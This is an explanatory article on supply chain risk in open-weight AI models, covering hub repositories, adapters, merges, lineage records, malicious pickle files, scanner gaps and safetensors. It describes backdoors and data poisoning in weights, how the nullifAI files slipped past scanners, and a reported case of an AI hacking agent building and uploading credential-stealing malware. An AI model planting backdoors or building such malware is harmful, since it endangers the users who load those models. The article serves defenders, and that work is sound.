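# Supply chain risk in open AI models: base models, adapters, datasets and merges

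## How open models are published, adapted and combined

In computing, supply chain risk is the risk that a part made, stored or delivered by someone else will harm the system that uses it. For artificial intelligence, these parts include data, models, software, hardware and outside services, according to NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), joint guidance from several national cyber security agencies. In its edition of that guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) warned that pre-trained models and third-party datasets are useful but can "bring existing compromise" into the organisation that adopts them.

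An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, for anyone to download. People share these models on public sites called model hubs, chiefly the one run by the company Hugging Face, which counts more than 2 million models and 1.5 million datasets on its hub. People often rework a model they have downloaded and upload the result, which others may then rework. A model in daily use can therefore have been changed by several strangers since a laboratory first trained it. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was 93 days behind the best closed ones, counting back to the day a closed model first reached the same score. That small gap helps explain why so many people build on open-weight models.

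### What a repository contains

Each published entry on a hub is a repository, in effect a folder with a version history. Wu (2026), in *Hugging Face Model Repositories*, lists the files in a typical one:

| File | What it holds |
|---|---|
| `README.md` | The model card: a description, a licence, the declared parent model |
| `config.json` | Settings such as the number of layers and their width |
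| `model-00001-of-000NN.safetensors`, and so on | The weights, usually in several pieces |
| `model.safetensors.index.json` | A directory of which weights are in which piece |
| `tokenizer.json` and two companion files | Rules for cutting text into tokens, the word fragments that a model reads |
| `generation_config.json` | Default settings for producing text |
| Python files (optional) | Program code for designs that standard software does not cover |

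The weights take up nearly all the space in a published model. They are labelled grids of numbers, and nobody can tell what the model will do by reading them. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2026) explains that sensitive information has a specific location in memory in traditional applications, whereas knowledge in a neural network is spread across all the weighted connections. Reviewers cannot search a weight file for a suspicious line as they can with source code.

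Weights also need code to run. The `config.json` in Wu's example describes a "llama" model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, but neither that file nor the weights define the arithmetic those layers perform. For a well-known design, the definition comes from Transformers, Hugging Face's Python library for running models, which the user has already installed. For a new design, the publisher can put Python files in the repository and point to them from `config.json`. The user then has to run a stranger's code on their own computer to use the model.

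A tokenizer comes with a chat template, a short script that turns a conversation into the exact text a model reads. A language model only continues a sequence of tokens, so the template adds special markers to separate the user's words from the model's. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* describes two chat models derived from Mistral-7B that use different markers. Either would perform drastically worse with the wrong ones. Editing the template can therefore change what a model does without changing its weights.

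Publishers can leave out the model card, which documents the model, according to Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation*. The card matters for tracing descent because publishers can list the model's parent or parents in its `base_model` field. The hub uses this self-declared entry to show the parent on the model's page and to let users search for the parent's descendants.

### What happens when a user loads a model by name

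One line of Python containing a name such as `google/gemma-7b` is enough to fetch a model and start it. Behind that line the library goes through roughly this sequence:

1. It turns the name into a version. The hub keeps each repository as a series of commits, saved states that each have a 40-character identifier. Unless the user asks for a particular one, the library takes the latest commit on the branch called "main", the default in Hugging Face's *Auto Classes*.
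2. It looks for that version's files on the user's disk, in the layout that Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache* describes, and downloads whatever is missing.
3. It reads the model type in `config.json` and picks the matching code from the installed library. If the design needs Python files from the repository, the library runs them only when the user has switched on an option named `trust_remote_code`, which is off by default.
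4. It builds an empty model of the right shape, with random or placeholder numbers where the weights will go.
5. It fills in the real weights. The library prefers safetensors, a format that stores only numbers and their descriptions, over files in pickle, Python's older way of saving objects, which can run code when a file is opened.
6. A second call, much like the first, loads the tokenizer and the chat template. From then on every conversation passes through the template on its way to the model.

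The files on a repository's "main" branch can change, so two colleagues who run the same line of code a month apart can receive different files under the same name. Hugging Face's *Loading models* advises anyone who runs a repository's custom code to specify the exact commit, so that later edits don't affect them. The same page mentions that the hub scans every repository for malware, but still tells users to take care.

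### Fine-tuning and adapters

Fine-tuning means further training an existing model, called the base model or parent, usually on a much smaller and more specialised dataset. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so the result is as large as the original. Each fully fine-tuned copy of GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, took up 350 gigabytes.

An adapter avoids the duplication. It is a small set of added weights that changes a base model's behaviour while the base itself stays fixed. The most common kind comes from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, short for low-rank adaptation. Take one grid of weights, W, from the base model. The adapted grid is

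W′ = W + BA

where B is a tall, narrow grid and A is a short, wide one. Multiplied together, they produce a grid the same size as W. Training changes only B and A. B starts out as all zeros, so at the first step the adapted model behaves exactly like its parent, and it moves away only as training goes on. (In practice a constant also scales BA up or down.)

The size of the adapter depends on its rank, which is the length of the narrow side of B and A. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the adapter's number of weights as the rank times the sum of the original grid's two sides. For example, a 4,096 by 4,096 grid has about 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, B and A each have 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 weights, for a total of 131,072, or less than 0.8% of the original number.

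Hu and colleagues cut the file for each specialised version of GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes by using rank-4 adapters on only some of the weight matrices. A hundred versions would take about 354 gigabytes, including the shared base model, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies. Adapters for smaller models can be smaller still. One example in Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation* consists of a 6.3-megabyte weights file and a settings file.

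An adapter of a few megabytes can change a model's behaviour about as effectively as retraining the model. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, Hu and colleagues trained 0.3 million added weights for a model of 125 million and scored 87.2 on average, against a previously published 86.4 for full fine-tuning. Small size is therefore less reassuring in an adapter than in a software plug-in.

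An adapter does nothing without its base model, so when the library finds an adapter, it reads the base model's name from the adapter's settings file and downloads that model as well, as Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* explains. A user who types one name therefore receives files from two repositories, which may have different owners.

An adapter doesn't have to remain a separate file. Anyone can add its update, BA, to the base weights, W, and save the result as ordinary weights. Hu and colleagues present this as an advantage because the combined model runs as fast as a fully fine-tuned one. However, a published model can therefore contain an adapter without any file that shows it.

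### Merges, quantized copies and distilled models

A merge is a model that someone makes by combining the weights of two or more models, without further training. The simplest recipe is a weighted average of each pair of corresponding weights:

W_merged = λW₁ + (1 − λ)W₂

with λ between 0 and 1. If a given weight is 0.30 in one parent and 0.10 in the other, an equal merge sets it to 0.20. With more parents, each gets a share and the shares add up to one. The grids have to match in shape, and the method works best when the parents are themselves fine-tunes of one base. Write the parents as W + Δ₁ and W + Δ₂, where each Δ is what fine-tuning changed, and the average becomes

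W_merged = W + λΔ₁ + (1 − λ)Δ₂

Averaging the weights of two models fine-tuned from the same base keeps the base in full but dilutes the changes each fine-tune made. Any flaw in the base that neither fine-tune altered therefore carries over to the merged model undiluted.

Merging models takes no training data and little computing power, and the person doing it does not need to know how either parent model was trained. The sample entry for a merge in Hugging Face's *Model Cards* lists two parent models from different accounts.

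Quantization makes a model smaller by storing each weight less precisely. A model with 8 billion weights needs 16 gigabytes and a data-centre chip at 16 bits per weight, but at 4 bits it needs about 4 gigabytes and can run on a good laptop. Many quantized copies use GGUF, a format for running models locally that puts weights, settings and chat template in one file. Hugging Face's *Model(s) Release Checklist* advises publishers to put quantized copies in separate repositories, with a link back to the original. Other people also make and upload quantized copies. Rounding changes so many of the stored numbers that a user cannot confirm a copy's origin simply by comparing it with the original file. A user with enough memory and disk space can avoid this problem by downloading the original and having the library quantize it during loading.

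In distillation, a developer trains a new model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. The student inherits from the teacher through these outputs, which serve as training data. It receives none of the teacher's weights and can have a different size and design. The hub has categories for four relationships between a model and its parent (fine-tune, adapter, quantized version and merge), but none for distillation.

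### Three kinds of compromise

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists five typical weaknesses in how models are packaged and distributed: tampered weights, malicious adapters, unsafe model code, manipulated tokenizers and vulnerable software dependencies. These are entry points. To judge a defence, it helps more to ask what goes wrong after one is exploited, and there are three main possibilities.

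A model file may run code when it is opened. Suppose a hospital analyst downloads a small model for sorting letters, with its weights stored in a pickle file. Opening the file starts a program that copies the passwords on her computer before the model has read a single letter. The model may still sort letters perfectly well.

An artefact may not be what its name suggests. Suppose a developer wants a well-known laboratory's model but mistakenly downloads one from an account whose name differs from the laboratory's by a single letter. The files are safe to open and the model answers sensibly, but it is a different model, so none of the laboratory's testing applies to it.

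The weights may also produce harmful behaviour. Suppose a volunteer publishes an adapter for reviewing contracts. It contains only numbers, comes from the account it appears to come from, and does well on every test. But its maker has also trained it to approve any contract that involves one supplier. This is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a specific trigger is present, so tests that don't include the trigger will miss it.

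Data poisoning is one way to produce such weights. The attacker places harmful examples in training data so that a model trained on it misbehaves, and the person training the model may be acting in good faith. According to slides by Vassilev, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, poisoning about 0.001% of the data can be enough to cause failures. Poisoning and backdoors are worth distinguishing, although Hashemi Natanzi and Tang treat backdoors as a special case of poisoning. Poisoned data can make a model worse overall without any trigger, and someone who holds the weights can plant a backdoor by editing them directly, without changing a dataset.

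A remedy for one kind of compromise may do nothing for the others. Safetensors would have protected the hospital analyst's passwords, but converting the contract adapter to safetensors would preserve its backdoor, because the backdoor is in the numbers. A signature is cryptographic proof that a file is unchanged since the holder of a given key or identity signed it. It could have alerted the developer who chose the wrong account, provided he checked whose signature it was. It would not reveal the backdoor in the contract adapter, which the volunteer can truthfully sign. Testing a model's behaviour has a chance of catching the adapter, but it would not have helped the analyst, because she would have had to open the file to run the test.

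## What the recorded family trees of models show

Anyone can trace a model's ancestry on Hugging Face as far back as uploaders have declared it in the `base_model` field. According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, the hub infers how a model relates to its parent, such as by fine-tuning or merging, but the uploader can override this with the `base_model_relation` field. Each declared link becomes a tag on the model. A fine-tune's tag begins with `base_model:finetune:` and ends with the parent's name. A program can collect these tags from every repository and join them into family trees.

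In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) mapped the recorded family trees of all 1.86 million models then on the hub. One of the smaller trees starts from Granite 3.1, a language model made by IBM, and contains 147 models. Five of Granite's 18 children are fine-tunes and 13 are quantized copies. Only two of the children, both fine-tunes, have children of their own, and one has far more descendants than the other. The tree spans five generations.

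Every model in the Granite tree except IBM's original has exactly one parent. Someone who has downloaded a model from the bottom of the tree can therefore always trace it back to that original, one link at a time.

### How a merge turns a tree into a network

A merge has at least two parents, and either parent may itself be a merge. Without merges, a model five generations below its origin has five ancestors. If every step were instead a merge of two models, the same five generations could hold 62 ancestors (2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32). Merges make the family a network in which several paths lead up from one model, and some may meet again at a shared ancestor.

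An example merge in Hugging Face's documentation has two parents, `Endevor/InfinityRP-v1-7B` and `l3utterfly/mistral-7b-v0.1-layla-v4`. If a user has a quantized copy of this merge, the copy's `base_model` entry should lead to the merge, whose own entry leads to the two parents. The second parent's name suggests that it derives from Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model from the French company Mistral AI. The first parent's name gives its size, 7 billion weights, but no ancestor, so the user has to check whether its model card names one. Shared ancestry matters because averaging two fine-tunes of the same base does not weaken that base's flaws. If both parents descend from Mistral-7B-v0.1, that is the first model to check. Otherwise, the user has two origins to investigate, plus everyone who changed the weights along the way.

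Researchers often leave merges out or simplify them. Laufer and colleagues excluded them when comparing relatives, and kept only the first-listed parent when measuring family depth. They warn that if merging becomes more popular, nearly every model on the hub could be connected in a single network. Saying that two models belong to the same family would then mean little. Merges are still rare, however. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, found that merged models' share of downloads fell from 3.8% in 2023 to 1.3% in 2025.

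### How deep the chains go

Most of what researchers know about these families comes from those two studies and a third, Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*. The three chose their models in different ways, and their percentages have different denominators:

| Study | Models covered | How the researchers found the parents |
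|---|---|---|
| Laufer and colleagues | All 1.86 million on the hub | Tags from the `base_model` field |
| Ma and colleagues | 109,211 that apps use or that are related to those | Fine-tuning links on model pages, followed up and down |
| Longpre and colleagues | 2,875 of the most downloaded, with 49.6% of all downloads | Paid annotators who read model cards, papers and code repositories |

Laufer and colleagues counted 191,072 fine-tuning links, 40,922 chains of two such links and 10,965 chains of three. Because they left out merges, each fine-tune has only one parent, so each chain of two corresponds to one model with a recorded grandparent, and each chain of three to one with a recorded great-grandparent. About 21% of recorded fine-tunes therefore start from a model that was already a fine-tune, and about 6% have at least three recorded generations above them.

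Ma and colleagues found that most model families stop after one or two generations or have no descendants at all, but a few run much longer. They found a depth of 40 below Cohere's Command R model and more than 15 below two older models, OpenAI's GPT-2 and Google's T5-small. Laufer and colleagues also found families nearly 40 generations deep.

These counts treat an obscure experiment the same as a model that thousands of people use. Longpre and colleagues instead weighted models by downloads. They took Hugging Face's download logs from June 2020 to August 2025, counted at most one download per user per day, and picked the 200 most downloaded models of each week. Their annotators recorded whether each model inherited its weights from another and how its makers had changed them. In a first round of changes, ordinary fine-tuning accounts for 21% of downloads, continued pre-training (further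 training on large amounts of general text) for 16% and quantization for 4%.

Longpre and colleagues report that 7% of downloads go to models with two or more rounds of changes. That figure may be too low, because their breakdown of the second round alone lists 7% for further pre-training, 5% for adapters and similar methods, and 4% for fine-tuning. Either some models count under more than one method or the 7% total leaves some out. Even if the true share were the sum of all three, 16%, people who download a popular model would usually get one that is at most a single step from its origin, so its ancestry would be quick to check. The other half of all downloads is spread over hundreds of thousands of less popular models, which the annotators did not examine.

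### A few ancestors, many descendants

The best-known figure on concentration comes from Ma and colleagues, who found that 161 models account for 98,436 descendants, or 90.1% of the 109,211 models in their collection. They began with 3,859 apps hosted on Hugging Face, 2,008 of which named the models they ran, 2,975 in all. A program then followed fine-tuning links from these models to their ancestors and descendants to build the full collection. Ma and colleagues call the 2,975 models that apps use directly "base models", but 42.8% of them are fine-tunes of other models.

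The 90.1% applies only to models with recorded ancestry and some connection to working software, not to the hub as a whole. Among those models, descent is extremely concentrated. A model could enter the collection only if an app used it or if a recorded link led to it from one that an app used. This favored large families, because the program could find them through any of their many members and then collect the rest. It also excluded models with no app and no declared relatives. The 98,436 descendants amount to about 5% of the 1.86 million models that Laufer and colleagues found at around the same time. The hub has grown since then, and *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026) gives a total of more than 3 million models.

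This concentration is a danger because each of the 161 ancestors has about 611 descendants on average, and 26 models in the collection have family trees more than 1,000 models wide. A backdoor in one of those models could reach every descendant whose later training did not remove it. Harmful code in an ancestor's file is less likely to spread this way, because people who fine-tune the model normally save their results to a new file, but it would still endanger those who open the original.

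The same concentration helps a defender. If a thorough inspection of one model takes an analyst a month, inspecting the 161 ancestors would take one analyst about 13 years, and inspecting all 109,211 models would take about 9,100 years. A large company or a government institute with enough staff could inspect the ancestors in a few months. The 161 ancestors probably have fewer than 161 developers, because laboratories tend to release a model in several sizes. Laufer and colleagues, for instance, treat two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen1.5 as founders of separate families, since neither descends from the other.

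Inspecting models by descent can also miss flaws shared between those separate families. Two sizes of one model may share training data, and poisoned examples in that data could give both the same flaw even if the hub shows no link between them. Inspecting an ancestor also misses any changes made after it was released. An inspection that found no problems in Granite 3.1 would cover IBM's work, but not the changes made in the 146 later models.

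A list of ancestors would also miss some of the accounts that reach the most people. In the year to August 2025, three organisations that mainly convert other developers' models into more convenient formats (lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community) received over 22% of downloads of models less than a year old. Longpre and colleagues compare their role to that of cloud providers. These conversions look unimportant in a family tree. Laufer and colleagues found that quantized copies and adapters are far less likely than fine-tunes to have offspring, and none of the 13 quantized children of Granite 3.1 had any. But a quantized copy is often the file that a person runs, so someone who took over a popular converter's account could reach many users without appearing as the ancestor of any other model.

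Original models can also rank differently by downloads than by number of children. In the snapshot Laufer and colleagues took, FLUX.1-dev, an image generator from Black Forest Labs, had the most children, while Falconsai's detector of explicit images had the most downloads. A sensible inspection list would combine the two rankings.

All these families also depend on one host, Hugging Face. Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy the company for $12.9 billion, but the deal still needs regulatory clearance and should close in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal*, 2026).

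### What the record leaves out

None of the three studies measured how many models declare no parent or the wrong one. Comparing the 191,072 fine-tuning links with the 1.86 million models doesn't show how many parent records are missing, because many models were trained from scratch and have no parent, and the count excludes links for adapters, quantized copies and merges. To measure how many are missing or wrong, researchers would have to take a random sample of models and identify each one's true parents without relying on the uploader, for instance by comparing weights.

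The gap is probably large. The `base_model` entry is part of the model card, and Laufer and colleagues found cards for only 67% of models. The uploaders of the remaining 600,000 or so have therefore not filled in the entry that would name a parent. Missing cards are far more common among models with no recorded relatives, but we would expect this whether those models are originals or undeclared copies. Longpre and colleagues hired people to record derivations, among other details, because the hub's metadata often misses them.

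Some model cards omit the parent model through oversight. In an edit titled *Also specify base_model here to display in the hub UI*, Hugging Face employee julien-c proposed adding the missing parent to one card by bartowski, who publishes many quantized models. Bartowski agreed to make the change by hand and added, "I'll have to include that from now on". If a prolific and cooperative publisher did not know about the field, many casual uploaders presumably don't either.

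A missing link also cuts off everything below it. Suppose, for illustration, that uploaders declare 90% of true parent links and that omissions are random. A search for the descendants of a flawed model would then find 90% of its children. It would find only 59% (0.9⁵) of its descendants five generations down, because all five links have to be recorded, and 35% at ten generations. The record is therefore least dependable for deep families, even if each uploader is fairly careful.

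An uploader who wrongly names a respected laboratory's model as the parent gives the new model undeserved credibility and makes it appear in searches among the models derived from that laboratory's work. Uploaders fill in the parent field themselves, so users should treat it as a claim to check.

Even when a model's parent is recorded correctly, the parent's documentation may not reach the child. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent's card is on average about twice as long as its child's, and that about 30% of derived models' cards contain wording marking them as automatically generated. Across 320,065 parent–child pairs, 15% of children had a different licence from the parent, and the changes were mostly from restrictive licences to permissive ones. Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on a derived model to include a copy of the agreement, but when the licence label changes,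 it most often becomes Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which requires a copy of the Gemma agreement. Safety warnings on a parent's card are unlikely to be passed on more reliably than these legal conditions.

The records are even less complete for datasets. Only 308 of the 3,859 apps that Ma and colleagues studied named their datasets directly. They used a language model to search the descriptions of apps and models for more, checked its answers by hand, and arrived at 2,406 datasets. They could link only 68 of these to another dataset. Longpre and colleagues found that models with disclosed and available training data fell from 79% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Someone who learns that a dataset contains poisoned examples will often have no way to list the models trained on it.

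### What stops people from tracing a model

Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, asked the people on both ends of the chain. They surveyed 50 producers, who publish models on Hugging Face, and 95 consumers, whose software on GitHub uses such models. Only 27.9% of the producers and 31.4% of the consumers said that they trace a model's lineage beyond its immediate parent. Respondents could choose several obstacles:

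| Obstacle to tracing | Producers | Consumers |
|---|---|---|
| Information is scattered across Hugging Face, GitHub and papers | 54.0% | 42.1% |
| The creators did not document the base model | 40.0% | 45.3% |
| Several overlapping adaptations are hard to disentangle | 36.0% | 24.2% |
| Derived models have no clear link to their parents | 36.0% | 22.1% |
| There is no standard format for lineage | 34.0% | 27.4% |
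| Inconsistent names make lineage hard to follow | 26.0% | 23.2% |

Fewer than one in ten of the people invited replied, and those who had struggled with tracing may have been more likely to answer, so the exact percentages should be given little weight. The two leading obstacles are still informative because they need different remedies. Better software could gather information scattered over three sites, but software that reads documentation can't identify a parent model that nobody recorded.

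The producers who complain about undocumented parent models also write documentation themselves, but only 22% said they fully document more than four-fifths of their own models. The main reason was lack of time. Secrecy about the base model ranked far lower, with about 10% naming it as a frequent barrier. This is mildly encouraging, because documentation generated automatically during training would help publishers who lack time, though not those who want to hide something.

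Users also put little pressure on publishers to disclose base models. When choosing a model, 48.8% of producers consider this disclosure critical, compared with 25.0% of consumers. Only 6.3% of consumers listed hidden or undocumented dependencies on other models among their three main worries about reusing models, while 42.1% listed performance that falls short of the publisher's claims.

People who do verify a base model mostly rely on what its publisher has written. The most common method, used by 60% of producers and 40% of consumers, is to read the hub's tags and model cards, which are the same entries that could be wrong about the parent. Many also consult academic papers or go by the publisher's reputation. Only 24% of producers and 14.7% of consumers audit the model by hand or inspect its weights.

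Ajibode and colleagues also asked respondents how they would find out which of their own models or applications a flawed ancestor had affected. Both groups rely more on testing behaviour than on systematically tracing dependencies. One producer answered, "Run targeted evaluations on my model." Such tests may well reveal an inherited bias, which tends to show up in ordinary use. A backdoor could well pass them, and a developer with no record of the model's descent would have no particular reason to look further.

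## Model files that run code, and what safetensors prevents

A pickle file, like the one in the hospital analyst example, is a list of instructions for rebuilding whatever the programmer saved, and Python carries them out as it reads the file. Most do routine things like start a list, add a number to it or attach a label. But one kind fetches a function by name, and another calls that function with inputs from the file. These two exist because some objects can't be rebuilt from numbers and text alone. An attacker can use them to fetch and call a function that runs system commands.

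The attacker's program has the same permissions as the person who opened the file. It can read her passwords and cloud keys, install more software or connect to a machine that the attacker controls.

PyTorch, the framework behind most open language models, long used pickle as its normal format. Its files are basically compressed pickles, according to the security firm ReversingLabs. PyTorch has since added a restricted way of reading them, described in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025). With the option `weights_only` switched on, PyTorch rebuilds only grids of numbers and simple types such as text, and it refuses to import anything else. The file is still a pickle, but the instructions that an attacker needs no longer work. An unrestricted pickle can restore a whole model, including its design, but the restricted mode restores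 only the weights, so the user has to get the design from somewhere else.

Digregorio and colleagues list formats besides pickle that can run code by design, including TensorFlow's SavedModel and older files from Keras, a library for building neural networks.

### Code that ships beside the weights

When a user enables `trust_remote_code` for a model with a new design, the Transformers library downloads the publisher's Python files and runs them, generally before it reads any weights. The code isn't restricted to defining the model, so it can do anything a malicious pickle can, whatever format the weights are in.

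Some developers turn on `trust_remote_code` for everyone who uses their software. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) analysed 1,156 Python files from 817 GitHub projects that use models with security warnings against them. None of the recurring patterns it found for loading models included a check on where the model came from. Some programs set `trust_remote_code=True` right beside the name of a flagged model. Anyone who runs such a program accepts the model publisher's code, probably without knowing they had a choice.

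### What people have found on the hub

The first widely reported search for malicious models came from JFrog, a company that sells security tools to software developers. Its researchers scanned new uploads to Hugging Face several times a day. In 2024, JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* reported around 100 models with harmful payloads, excluding false alarms. About 95% of them were PyTorch models, according to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Around 20% opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets someone elsewhere run commands on the user's computer.

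According to JFrog, most of the "malicious" payloads on the hub come from researchers and bug hunters, whose code may do something as harmless as opening the calculator. One model that JFrog examined closely instead opened a reverse shell to a real address on a South Korean research network. The evidence suggested that researchers were behind this one too. A nearly identical model, from an account called star23, came with a warning not to download it. JFrog's team connected a decoy computer full of fake secrets to the attacker's server, but nobody typed a command, and the connection dropped after a day.

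JFrog believes there were victims, because users had posted complaints about a dangerous payload on the page of another star23 model. Hugging Face then blocked that model. But a user could have found the payload with a scanner, so the complaints don't show that it ran on anyone's machine.

In February 2025 ReversingLabs described two more models with reverse shells. It named the technique "nullifAI" because Hugging Face's scanner had not flagged either model as unsafe. ReversingLabs had reported both on 20 January, and Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours and improved the scanner. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation's record, *nullifAI*, also lists two malicious files. These models also looked like experiments, since they did not imitate any popular model and PyTorch's standard loading function could not open them. One was named "ballr7", which Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models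 found on Hugging Face Hub* compares to the names of models JFrog had found earlier, such as "baller13". ReversingLabs reports no victims.

Fifteen months later, on 8 May 2026, The Next Web's *The AI industry's model and agent skill repositories are full of malware* (2026) reported "hundreds of malicious models" on Hugging Face and presented nullifAI as the technique behind them. Its evidence is old, consisting of JFrog's count of more than 100 models, the technique that ReversingLabs had described, and scanner totals that go up to April 2025. It mentions no new nullifAI model. The security company Acronis published new research that month on a different threat. Its researchers found attackers using Hugging Face repositories to store malware for Windows, Linux and Android, as VPNCentral's *Hackers abuse Hugging Face and ClawHub to spread malware through AI tools* reports. In these attacks,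 the hub is one step in a longer infection process, and a victim can be infected without loading a model.

A small number of new malicious models appeared in 2026. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face*, a report on a personal website, describes one from March. The uploader labelled it a Qwen2 language model, but the repository held no weights, only a 10-kilobyte pickle that opened a reverse shell. After three days on the hub, it had 108 downloads, and none of the hub's scanners had flagged it. There were probably far fewer than 108 victims, if any, because automated programs also download new uploads and the account's name, LQCTestingSpace, suggests another experiment.

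ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) recounts JFrog's findings on a case from 24 November 2026, in which a new account uploaded a fake Llama model containing a program that stole credentials. JFrog's researchers concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested the malware. The agent, an offensive hacking tool called ARTEX, was running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Fourteen seconds after the upload, its test run triggered the stealer on its own machine, and the stealer posted the agent's API key and database password to Hugging Face.

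The fake Llama model contained three ways to run the stealer. The first was Python code that needed `trust_remote_code`. The second was a pair of pickle files, which PyTorch 2.6 and later block by default. The third was the chat template, for which Transformers has its own safeguard. On up-to-date software, then, the stealer could run only if the user had switched on `trust_remote_code`. Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published another model that contained only code and no weights. Hugging Face showed no warning for it.

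Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day. Only two were malicious models. Nine were tests of how software loads a tokenizer, and two were for collecting stolen data. JFrog's researchers found no data from a real victim, and they do not know who was directing the agent. The stealer sent stolen data through Hugging Face's own upload service, so a company that watches for connections to unfamiliar servers would have seen nothing unusual. ThreatRoundup suggests letting machines that load models download from the hub but not upload to it.

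Nobody has documented a stolen password or a damaged system from any of these uploads. That is only partly reassuring, because a victim whose keys leaked would have little reason to suspect a model they had loaded weeks earlier.

### Flagged, vulnerable and malicious

Scanner totals are far higher than these cases would suggest because they count flagged models, which are models where something matched a scanner's rule. A malicious model contains code that someone put there to do harm. Security specialists normally use "vulnerable" for software with a weakness that an attacker could exploit, such as a library that opens pickles without restriction, but Nguyen and colleagues use it for every model in a public database run by the scanning company Protect AI, whatever the reason for the listing.

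| Number of models | What the number counts | Best description |
|---|---|---|
| 51,700 | Models with an "unsafe or suspicious" finding in Protect AI's scans up to April 2025 | Flagged |
| 16,977 | Models in Protect AI's public database in January 2026 | Flagged |
| About 100 | Models with harmful payloads in the 2024 search | Malicious, some probably tests |
| 91 | Models that researchers found by monitoring the hub for three months | Malicious |
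| 2 | nullifAI models | Malicious, probably tests |

Digregorio and colleagues take the figures of 51,700 flagged models and 91 malicious ones from earlier work. The flagged models were about 3.7% of the 1.41 million repositories that Protect AI had scanned by April 2025. They outnumber the malicious models counted in 2024 by some 500 to one. That ratio is rough because the two searches used different methods at different times, but it is large enough to make headlines based on the flagged total misleading.

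Some flagged models come from reputable publishers. Of the 16,977 flagged models, the one mentioned most often in GitHub code is a test file from Hugging Face, with 976 mentions in 350 projects. The one with the most fine-tuned versions is YOLO11, uploaded by its developer, Ultralytics. Flagging such models can still be useful because an attacker who took over the publisher's account could easily target users who routinely open its pickle files.

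### How well the scanners work

Hugging Face scans uploads with ClamAV, a general malware scanner; Picklescan, which examines pickles; and services from Protect AI and JFrog. JFrog pointed out in its 2024 post that the hub marks suspicious pickles as unsafe but still lets people download them.

Picklescan checks the functions that a pickle would call against a blocklist of dangerous ones and raises an alarm if it finds a match. Python has a great many functions, and ReversingLabs notes that researchers at the security firm Checkmarx found some that could run code but were missing from the list. PyTorch's restricted mode instead permits only a short list of harmless types, so its developers don't have to anticipate every dangerous function. The nullifAI models exposed another problem, which Hugging Face has since addressed. The scanner and Python interpreted unusual files differently, so a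 file could get past the scanner and still run.

Digregorio and colleagues put all four tools to the test. They had found six previously unknown flaws in Keras and Skops, two libraries with loading modes that are supposed to be safe. Several weeks after the flaws became public, and with Hugging Face's permission, they uploaded a file that exploited each one, along with another harmful Keras model and four harmless ones. The hub gave the files these labels:

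| Files uploaded | "Unsafe" | "Safe" | No label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 harmful | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 harmless | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The test used only eleven files, most of them chosen to be difficult, so it can't give an error rate for ordinary uploads. It does show that a file can be labeled "Safe" even if no scanner could check it. Both harmful files that received the label were in a format that none of the four tools supported, and Protect AI's scanner returned "No issue" for them when "unable to check" would have been accurate. The hub shows the most severe of the four verdicts, so it flagged some harmful files that only one scanner had detected, but it also showed every false alarm.

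Such labels influence people. Digregorio and colleagues surveyed 53 people who had shared or loaded models, and 39 said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a hub with scanners. When shown a line of code that loads a Keras model, respondents rated their comfort at an average of 4.5 out of 10 with the library's "safe mode" off and 7.8 with it on. With it on, the number worried about code execution fell from 44 to 8. Three of the six flaws were in that mode. Keras's developers have fixed them, but Google's security team told the researchers that loading untrusted models "is like running untrusted code" and that the team would no longer treat the mode as a security boundary.

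The newer Keras format, which was meant to avoid pickle's problem, describes a model's design in JSON, a plain text format for labelled data. But the description can specify functions for Keras to call, and the researchers found ways to specify dangerous ones. A file that looks like pure data can therefore run code if the program reading it treats some of the data as instructions.

### How safetensors works

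Safetensors avoids this because its format has no place for a model's design, function names or instructions of any kind.

The first eight bytes of a safetensors file give the length of a header. The header is JSON text that lists each grid of weights with its name, number type, dimensions, and the positions where its data starts and ends. It can also hold a few lines of free text, such as a note on which program wrote the file. The rest of the file is the weights, one grid after another. For example, a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, each stored in two bytes, could have the type `BF16`, the shape `[4096, 4096]` and, if it comes first, the positions 0 and 33,554,432 (4,096 × 4,096 × 2). To load the grid, the library copies those bytes into memory and labels them with the type and shape from the header, without looking up any function named in the file.

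The library makes several checks as it reads the file. It rejects a header larger than 100 megabytes, which could otherwise tie up the computer. The dimensions of each grid must match the length of its data. The stretches of data must follow one another without overlaps or gaps, and the last must end where the file ends. Gaps would let someone hide another file in the unused space.

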